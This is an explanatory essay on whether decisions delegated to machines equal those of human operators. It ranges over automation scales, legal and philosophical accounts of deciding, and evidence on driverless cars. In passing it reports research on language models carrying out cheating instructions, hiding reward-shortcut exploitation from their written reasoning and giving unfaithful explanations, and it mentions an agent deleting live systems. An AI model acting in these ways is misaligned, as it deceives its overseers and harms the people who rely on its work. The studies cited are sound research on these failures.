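# Are decisions delegated to machines equivalent to decisions by human operators?

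## What it means to delegate a decision to a machine

Machines now make many decisions that people used to make, such as when a car brakes, what a customer pays for health insurance, who receives a public benefit and, in some weapon systems, what to fire at. Some people hold that nothing essential changes when a machine takes over a decision. Others, mostly engineers, social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, reply that human and machine decisions differ in ways that matter, especially when something goes wrong and someone has to answer for it. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the different claims that the word "equivalent" covers.

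A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. An officer in a government agency decides claims for disability payments. She reads the medical reports and the claimant's work history, compares them with the legal test for disability, and grants or refuses the claim. The agency then replaces her with a program. When staff run the program on a thousand of her old files, its answer matches hers in 990.

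### Delegating to a person and to a program

In the loose sense common in engineering, a *decision* is a choice among possible actions that determines what happens next. The program decides claims in this sense, but philosophers dispute whether it does so in any stricter sense. The *operator* is the person, such as a driver, a pilot, a weapons crew member or the claims officer, who makes or carries out a decision within a larger system. *Delegation* means giving another person or a machine the task of deciding, within limits the delegator sets.

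*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of software that carries out tasks from written instructions, defines delegation in nearly the same way, as a transfer of authority to execute a task on a user's behalf. It adds that vague instructions leave the software more discretion. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation hands over more than the work. It also assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore involves accountability for the result. The agency's program can clearly take over the work, but if they are right, it would also have to take on authority, responsibility and accountability, which it may be unable to do.

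The officer was herself a delegate, because the legislature gave the agency the power to decide claims and the agency gave it to her. But if a new rule seemed likely to shut out people with epilepsy, she could tell her manager, and if she thought the rule unlawful, she could refuse to apply it. She could also tell anyone entitled to ask why she had refused a claim. Her manager could warn or dismiss her if she grew careless, which gave her a reason to take care. The manager can correct or withdraw the program, but the threat of withdrawal does not change how it decides claims.

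Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured one part of this contrast, the willingness to refuse, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their experiments, people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money, or declare income for tax. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions that asked for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

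The models in those experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and an explicit prohibition at the end of the instructions made them comply much less often. This suggests that the gap depends on how developers build and instruct a model, and some developers try to build models that can object. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that accepting human oversight "does not mean blind obedience", though the preface acknowledges that the model's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals.

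Human subordinates do not always speak up either. Tomašev and colleagues borrow organisation theory's idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a person who accepts an authority will follow without much thought. They also cite research in aviation and medicine on juniors who keep quiet because a senior colleague far outranks them. So it is fair to compare the program with an officer who could object but sometimes would not.

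Scale is another difference. If the officer misreads a report, one claimant suffers, but if the program misreads a certain kind of report, it does so in every file that contains one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people may send it the same message. This description applies at least as well to the claims program.

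### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*Automation* is a very broad term. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) uses a definition that covers any device or system that does some or all of what a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. In a forum talk recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab applies a similar definition to the unmanned balloons carrying explosives that Austria sent against Venice in 1849.

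*Autonomy* is harder to define. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, calls cruise control automated, because the driver supervises it and stays in charge of the car, and calls a vehicle autonomous when it can make decisions without a driver's input. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find no clear line between the two. Where a machine falls depends on how often it needs an operator, how well it copes with uncertain surroundings and how many of the decisions in its task it can handle. The engineering body SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), rejects the word "autonomous" for driving systems, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands.

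*Full autonomy* can therefore mean only that a machine decides and acts with no person approving or supervising the individual decision. People still wrote the program, chose its task and set its limits.

Engineers often describe the operator's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of observing a situation, making sense of it, deciding and acting. A person *in the loop* must approve each decision before anything happens. A person *on the loop* watches while the machine acts, and can override it. When the person is *out of the loop*, the machine acts without either check. The National Academy of Engineering record uses older names for the first two arrangements, management by consent and management by exemption.

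A person who must approve a machine's decisions may not think about them. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement.

### Scales of automation

Engineers have worked out finer scales than these three positions. The best known is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer, drew up with William Verplank in 1978. The table lists the levels, roughly as Hornbæk and colleagues word them, alongside the claims office example.

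| Level | What the computer does | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the file and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every decision the law allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The screen lists the two that fit the file |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The refusal goes out when she clicks "approve" |
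| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a set time | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The refusal goes out and she receives a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She finds out only if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | She sees only the cases that the program selects for her |
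| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | No officer has any part in it |

The officer is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to place, because an officer who receives a copy of every letter might still reverse a bad refusal the next morning, but only after the claimant has received it.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The agency could automate most of these stages and still have a person decide every claim. For example, a program might fetch and summarise hospital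 records, leave the choice to the officer, and then send the letter and start the payments.

The step from the second stage to the third matters most here. Hornbæk and colleagues point out that a system that only analyses draws inferences, while one that chooses must also contain assumptions about costs and values, whether stated or not. Estimating that a claimant has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the legal test is analysis. Before a system can refuse her on that estimate, someone must have decided how bad it is to turn away a disabled person compared with paying a healthy one.

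Driving has its own scale, from 0 to 5, which SAE International builds around who does what:

- At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking.
- At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed.
- At level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
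- At level 4 it needs nobody to take over, though it still works only under limited conditions, such as one district or one type of road.
- At level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could.

Even at level 5 the driving task excludes choosing the destination and deciding when to travel, so this too is delegation within limits.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SAE scale is still the most widely used, despite complaints about its clarity. Its levels describe the roles designers intended, regardless of what people do. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car still has the role of taking over. These roles are technical, so a level alone does not determine who is legally at fault in a crash.

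Chesterman shows how much a driver's behaviour can differ from what a car's design requires. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In theory the car was at level 2, so its safety driver had to watch the road. Police concluded that the driver had most likely been watching a streamed television show, as though the car were at level 3.

### Five senses of "equivalent"

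None of these scales measures whether the machine's decision is equivalent to the operator's. Suppose appeal judges uphold the claims program's decisions as often as they upheld the officer's. The program then has *equivalence in outcome*, meaning its decisions are as good as hers by an agreed measure.

*Equivalence in process* requires the machine to do what a person does when deciding, such as weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion. One man would receive the same refusal letter from the officer or the program, even if they reached the decision differently. The officer refused him because his doctor described a back injury that had healed, while the program may have refused him because his file resembled, in forty recorded features, files that the agency had refused before.

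The officer also did things that no one had thought to write down. She telephoned claimants who had left out a page, and she noticed when a local clinic started ticking the wrong box on its forms. *Equivalence in role* means that the machine can take the operator's place while the rest of the system works as before. The program does not meet this definition because it does not do these other tasks, and the office may get worse without them even if all the program's answers on complete files are sound.

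*Equivalence in legal effect* means that the law gives the machine's output the same force as a decision by an authorised person. If the statute requires "an officer" to decide, the program's refusal may have no force, even if it matches word for word what the officer would have written. The legislature could fix this with one sentence declaring that the program's output counts as an officer's decision. That declaration could equally cover a program that got half its cases wrong, so either equivalence in legal effect or equivalence in outcome can exist without the other.

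The remaining kind is *equivalence in responsibility*, which means that people can hold someone responsible for the machine's decision as fully as they could for the operator's. Suppose the legislature has made the program's letters valid. The program wrongly refuses a woman with multiple sclerosis, and she loses her flat. The manager who bought the program never saw her file, and the programmers have never heard of her. It is not obvious that anyone can be held responsible for the refusal as fully as the officer could have been.

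### Responsibility, accountability and liability

How serious that is depends on what "responsible" means, and the woman's case shows three meanings. If the officer had refused her before the program existed, after skipping the neurologist's letter, the officer would bear *moral responsibility*, meaning that it would be fitting to blame her for what she did. She would also have *accountability*, a duty to explain and justify the decision to others who can impose consequences, such as her manager or a tribunal. This duty does not depend on fault, so it covers her good decisions too. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. The agency may have to pay the woman what she lost, and the law can impose that duty even where nobody was careless, for instance if the officer had relied in good faith on a report that a clinic had mixed up.

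When the program replaces her, liability is the easiest of these to preserve, since the agency can pay as before. Accountability is harder, because the agency can appoint someone to explain the program's refusals, but that person may have little to cite beyond a score and a threshold. Chesterman treats cases like this, where a public authority hands its powers to an algorithm, as a problem of legitimacy, separate from the risk management that dominates the debate about cars. Moral responsibility is the most doubtful, because no one read the neurologist's letter or decided to skip it. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which blame seems appropriate, though no one meets the conditions for it.

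People who see full autonomy as the natural endpoint of automation argue that if the program's decisions are equivalent to the officer's, having her approve or watch them adds only cost and delay. This holds only if the equivalence covers everything she contributed, including having someone to answer for the refusals. A match on 990 files out of a thousand is mainly evidence that the outcomes are similar.

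## Whether a machine's output is a decision at all

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about whether the Australian Taxation Office had made a decision when its computer sent a letter that no official had read. Joseph Pintarich had not filed four years of tax returns on time. In November 2014 the office told him that he owed roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to an officer named Ian Celantano.

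The two men spoke by telephone in early December and left with different understandings of what they had agreed. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that the matter would be over if he paid by February, and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter before he had seen it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January.

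Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office kept considering the interest, and in May 2016 it waived only part of it. Pintarich argued that the office no longer had the power to do this because it had already decided the matter in December 2014.

All three judges read the letter much as Pintarich had, but he still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. The letter was such an act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. He had concluded that Pintarich could have until January to pay, so in the majority's view the letter communicated a real decision about timing but only an apparent one about interest. The two judges conceded that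 this might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr thought it was as if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with an error and signed it without checking. A court's order is still a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr argued that nobody could rely on an official's letter if officials could disown it by pointing to what they had been thinking.

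In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) doubts the majority's prediction that such cases will be rare, because Australian agencies use so much automation. She also regrets that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

The case does not settle whether a fully automatic output is a decision, because an officer had handled the request and the court could ask him what he had concluded. No officer handles the claims that the disability office's program refuses. Read literally, the majority's test would mean that the program never makes a decision, but the majority accepted that the test might not fit every issue. Some statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

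The judges understood "decision" in two different ways. If a decision is a public act that people can rely on, a machine's output can easily be one. If it is also an event in a mind, the answer depends on what kind of event is required and whether anything in a machine could qualify.

### Deciding, choosing and executing a process

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, allowed that computers decide but denied that they choose. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his 1976 book of that name, explains the contrast. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can ultimately write down. Choosing is the product of judgement, which takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotions. His argument has roughly four steps:

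1. Important decisions call for choice, and so for judgement.
2. Judgement requires human qualities such as compassion and wisdom.
3. Computers will always lack these qualities.
4. People should therefore never let computers make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence proves possible.

In the claims office, comparing a claimant's score with a threshold is what Weizenbaum calls deciding, while setting the threshold is choosing, because it depends on a judgement of values. The third step of his argument is the weakest, because "always" makes it a prediction about every future machine. His conclusion is about what people should permit, so a program's refusal of a claim could still be a decision, though one that nobody should have delegated to it.

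Some philosophers deny machines even this much. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write that from philosophical, ethical, legal and technical standpoints machines cannot "decide", "choose" or "act". They "execute processes". This appears in a footnote, which refers the reader to Wood (2026), an article on autonomous weapons that mostly takes the point for granted. The reasoning seems to be this:

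1. Only an agent can make a decision.
2. An agent has a will.
3. A machine has no will, since it only receives inputs and gives outputs, sometimes with an element of chance.
4. So a machine does not make decisions.

The third step needs more support, because a brain also receives inputs and gives outputs, so that description alone can't show that a will is missing. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a fuller version, common among philosophers, in which an agent must have its own goals and have deliberated about them. People give an AI system its goals. Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), adds that a human caseworker in a welfare office can consider something that is missing from the formula, while a machine can do only what its programming allows.

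Wood and Rebera also overstate their case by including "legal" in their list, given Kerr's dissent and the statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's.

Wood and Rebera make a better argument about judgement. An experienced soldier often sees what matters in a situation without consulting a rule. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make a person hold fire. They contend that nobody can write this sensitivity down as rules. If anyone could, developers would probably have programmed it in already.

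But modern AI systems learn most of what they do from examples rather than from rules written by developers. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, recall that in the 1960s many theorists thought only innate, rule-governed structures could explain people's open-ended use of language. Large language models later produced fluent text after training on examples, with no such structures built in. So a machine might acquire a skill that nobody can codify. This doesn't show that any machine has acquired this one, and a model that writes sensibly about a bathing soldier might still fail to notice him through a drone's camera.

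### Actions that a machine can copy

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave a more precise account of what machines can take over. They classified actions by how they relate to the behaviour that carries them out. In a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a golf swing, people try to make much the same movements every time. A machine, or a person who knows nothing about golf, could reproduce the swing by copying the movements.

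In a *polimorphic* action, the right behaviour depends on the social situation. For example, a cheerful "good morning" works the first time you pass a colleague in the corridor, but if you repeat it in the same tone every time, you will seem to be mocking her. No fixed set of movements always works as a greeting, and knowing how to vary them takes an understanding of the society you are in. Collins and Kusch concluded that machines can take over mimeomorphic actions by reproducing the behaviour, but that a machine without this social understanding cannot perform polimorphic ones.

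A claims officer performs both kinds of action. Adding up twelve months of earnings is close to mimeomorphic. A polimorphic example is deciding whether a man "works" when he sits unpaid in his brother's shop two mornings a week because his family worries about leaving him alone. If the program disagreed with the officer on ten files in a thousand, those ten could well be files like this man's.

Language models have made this boundary harder to defend. They adjust a greeting to the occasion, and they would probably give a sensible answer about the man in the shop. Collins and Kusch could reply that a model gets its skill from the writing of millions of people who do understand, and may go wrong where customs are changing or nobody has written about them. Their opponents would answer that anything that can vary its behaviour appropriately across enough unfamiliar cases has all the understanding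 there is to have.

### The functionalist reply

That answer belongs to *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does, whatever it is made of. A belief, for example, is a state that perception tends to produce and that guides action together with desires. Applied to decisions, the argument runs:

1. To decide is to have states that do certain jobs, such as representing the options, comparing them in the light of a goal, settling on one and starting to act on it.
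2. States made of any suitable material can do these jobs.
3. Some machines have states that do them.
4. So some machines make decisions.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took a similar approach to agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Their agent must be able to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt, and change the rules by which it does so. They did not require consciousness or free will. They also held that whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which people describe it. A game-playing program looks adaptive to someone who sees only its moves, but someone who can read its code may see that it follows a fixed learning rule.

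Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, break agency down further into seven capacities: representing the situation and the available options, having goals, assigning expected value to options, selecting and starting an action, planning, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. By this measure, the vacuum cleaner may be more of an agent than the claims program, which represents files and selects an outcome but doesn't learn from its mistakes if it applies a fixed formula.

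Critics may find this account too broad. If a vacuum cleaner decides when to clean, the word has lost most of what made it interesting in the claims office. Functionalists can accept this and reply that the interesting differences are of degree. The two sides then disagree about whether the functionalists' list of jobs is complete. Someone who thinks that deciding also requires consciousness, or goals that one has set for oneself, will reject the first premise, whatever machines are shown to do. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, which mainly form sub-goals and plans, but they see no reason in principle why agents could not form their own goals.

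People can also call something a decision-maker without blaming it for its decisions. Spiegel cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it reasonable to treat computers as having purposes but did not think this was enough to make them moral agents.

Even if functionalism were entirely correct, it would show only that the program decides, not that its process is equivalent to a person's. The officer and the program that each refused the man with the back injury would both have decided, though their internal states played different roles in producing the refusal.

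### Autonomy in engineering and in Kant

Part of the dispute comes from the word "autonomous". Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, distinguish two uses. Engineers call a system autonomous if it operates without a person prompting each step. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which means acting on principles it has reflected on and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani argue that no current AI system has this capacity, and that confusing the two uses is a category mistake.

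Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. If the claims program runs for a year with nobody checking it, it has a great deal of engineering autonomy, but it has never considered whether the legal test for disability is fair. A new officer whose manager reviews every file before a letter goes out has little engineering autonomy, yet she can conclude that the test is unjust and resign over it.

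On Hedlund's account, even a factory robot repeating a programmed routine can qualify in the engineering sense. Spiegel points out that a learning algorithm works more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does, but more independence of this kind doesn't obviously amount to endorsing a principle.

People who agree that machines lack autonomy in Kant's sense still draw opposite conclusions. Battaglia argues that this difference between humans and machines supports, at least in principle, the moral case against giving machines authority over human life and death, however advanced the technology becomes. Wood defends some fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that machines never decide anything. He reasons that the decision therefore belongs to the soldier who sets the weapon's targets and limits and then launches it. Choosing between these views requires knowing whether a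 person's earlier decision covers what the machine later does.

### The person who adopted the rule

Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, gives a simple example of a person who acts on a machine's output but still makes the decision himself. After getting drenched too often, he decides to take an umbrella whenever the forecast on his phone puts the chance of rain above 30 per cent. He then checks the phone each morning and follows the rule. Williamson argues that he, rather than the phone, made the decision when he adopted the rule, and that he has only himself to blame if he gets soaked.

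A little arithmetic supports him. Let *w* be how bad it is for him to get soaked and *c* how bad it is to carry an umbrella, and suppose that the umbrella keeps him dry. If the probability of rain is *p*, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella at home is *p* × *w*, so carrying it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*w*. A threshold of 30 per cent therefore means that he regards a soaking as a little more than three times as bad as carrying the umbrella. The forecast supplies *p*, but he alone decides how bad one nuisance is compared with the other. Williamson adds that an explicit rule is easier to judge and improve than a hunch each morning.

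The example is convenient because he understands the rule completely, so he knows when he adopts it what he will do at 20 per cent and at 70. He can also ignore the rule when the sky looks black, and he is the one who gets wet. In the claims office, the manager adopts the rule and the claimant bears the consequences. That matters a good deal for who should answer for the refusal, but it doesn't change where the decision came from. If the manager orders the program to refuse anyone who earned more than a stated sum last year, she has in effect decided all those cases in advance.

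Now suppose that the agency trains a program on 50,000 old files. Nobody writes a rule about earnings or anything else. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program's answers resemble past decisions. Williamson can still say that the manager adopted a rule, which is to do whatever the program recommends. But the manager can find out what will happen to a woman with multiple sclerosis and an irregular work history only by running the program. The manager has decided to use the program, but it would be odd to say that she has also decided to refuse this woman, whose case she has never considered.

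AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is an even clearer case. Chai and Railton report that it played better as its developers removed human input, and that it found entirely new moves. The developers chose the games and the learning method but not the moves, which most of the developers could not have found themselves.

Wood tries to extend the earlier decision to learning systems with the example of a thermostat that senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to keep him comfortable. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Wood insists that the thermostat was under his control all along and that he forgot about his colleague. This is persuasive because he set the goal and the machine learned only how to reach it. A disability claim is different. The goal is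 to apply the legal test fairly, and much of the difficulty is in working out what that requires in a particular case.

In a footnote, Wood excludes systems that go on learning after deployment, because his argument assumes that people keep ultimate control over the program. His thermostat, which improves its readings by machine learning, seems uncomfortably close to the systems he excludes.

Medsker and Virmani make the general claim more strongly. They write that what looks like a system deciding is always the result of objectives and limits that people chose. If an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, people designed its permissions, trained it and authorised its use. This is a good reason to investigate those people, but it doesn't show that the machine decided nothing. The legislature wrote the officer's legal test, the agency trained her and her manager gave her the files, yet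 nobody concludes that she made no decisions. Anyone who holds that she decides and the program doesn't has to point to some other difference, such as her ability to refuse an instruction or to act for reasons of her own.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Acting for reasons is the element of this that researchers can partly test. A language model can give an explanation with its answer, much as the officer writes reasons in a refusal letter. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. If those steps show what produced the answer, the model's process might look rather like deliberation.

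Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a planted shortcut earned a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

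Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. The researchers asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on. This test catches only some unfaithful reasoning, but the spread across these models, all of them now old, suggests that the problem depends heavily on the model and the kind of question.

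*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal workings. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

Other evidence, however, shows that models have at least some access to what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained two models to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly assigned weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered to them, the answers correlated with the true weights at roughly 0.5,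 where 1 would be perfect agreement. Practice at reporting made the answers more accurate.

People also have imperfect access to the reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent of the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent preferred the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

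In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

These figures do not allow a direct comparison between people and models. Choosing between stockings or photographs is trivial, and the researchers designed both the swaps and the planted hints to catch misreporting. None of the experiments shows how often a claims officer's written reasons are the real ones. They do undermine one quick argument for favoring the officer over the program, that she knows why she refused a claim and the program can't know why it did. They also give no reason to deny that models decide,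 since the shoppers who misjudged their own motives had still chosen a pair of stockings.

In one respect, the program is easier to check than a human officer. In *Pintarich* the court had to reconstruct an officer's state of mind from his testimony, a telephone note and what he did afterwards, and nobody could rerun his decision with one document removed. The agency can rerun the refused woman's file without the neurologist's letter, keeping everything else the same. If the score does not change, the letter made no difference to the refusal, whatever explanation the program printed.

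## Whether equal results make a machine's decision equal

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made a careful early case for judging machine decisions by their results. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Computers can make decisions, in the sense that they can analyse a situation, compare the options and select one.
2. How well a computer makes a particular kind of decision is an empirical question, which people can settle only by gathering evidence.
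3. People should let a computer decide whenever that serves their goals and values better than having a person decide.
4. So no kind of decision is off limits to computers in advance, except decisions about what our basic goals and values should be and which of them take priority.

Moor made an exception for basic values because people judge every other decision by them. If a computer changed those values, people would have nothing further to judge the change by. For other decisions, he thought it was rarely useful to ask whether a computer decides the way a person does. A draughts program of the time looked a few moves ahead, like a human player, but it scored each position with a polynomial, so whether it played like a person depends on which part of the process one describes.

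Competence is easier to test for some decisions than for others. If a gambler keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. When a professor grades essays, nobody can count the correct grades, so anyone checking her work has to look at her reasons. Moor thought computers could pass this kind of test too. He cited MYCIN, a medical program that recommended drugs for infections and could list the rules behind its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

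MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. A good reason supports a decision even if something else caused the decision, but it is then a weaker basis for predicting how the model will decide the next case.

Moor did not think that the most accurate decision-maker should always decide. Sparing people from dull or dangerous work might be worth some loss of competence, and people enjoy making some decisions themselves. But he rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. He imagined a future in which computers drove cars and greatly reduced deaths, but accidents soared whenever people overrode them. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for removing the override. Driverless cars now exist, so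 people can test part of his example.

### Statistical rules against expert judgement

Psychologists were comparing experts with mechanical rules well before Moor wrote. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all the studies.

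Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) counted 136 such studies. The formula did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts did better in 8. A later meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical methods had an average advantage of about 10 per cent. That advantage is modest, but a formula also costs much less than a psychiatrist. The usual explanation for the advantage is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while an expert's weighting varies from case to case.

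These studies compare ways of combining information. People still chose what to measure, and they often supplied the measurements, for example by rating an interview. Meehl himself described another limit. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but the professor broke his leg on Thursday. Someone who knows this would be right to ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts see such exceptions far too often, and so override the formula when it is right.

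The comparison also needs an outcome that someone can record, such as reoffending. It can't be used for questions like whether the man who sits in his brother's shop counts as working.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driving is a better test of the whole task, because the machine gathers the information, chooses and acts. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares all their crashes, regardless of fault, with police records for human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people never report. By this comparison, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these more serious crashes, where average drivers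 would have had about 58.

A company has an interest in such numbers, so an outside check is useful. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, carried one out in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report tiny scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. They read the reports of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and excluded about a quarter, including those on private property. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have reported, only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes.

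Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), shows that the rate varied by city. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the mileage came from Waymo, but the institute, like the company, found that the driverless cars crashed less often overall.

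Both comparisons leave out motorways and snow, and they provide little evidence about deaths alone. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's whole distance. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. William Riggs, an expert interviewed for the article, thinks the best driverless technology has fewer collisions than people do, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. Waymo's competitors do not publish enough mileage data.

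Whether the results are equal also depends on which operator the machine is compared with. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, since those people are on its roads. But a sober, attentive driver can't use these figures to find out whether the car is better than she is. To make that comparison, Waymo would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which nobody records.

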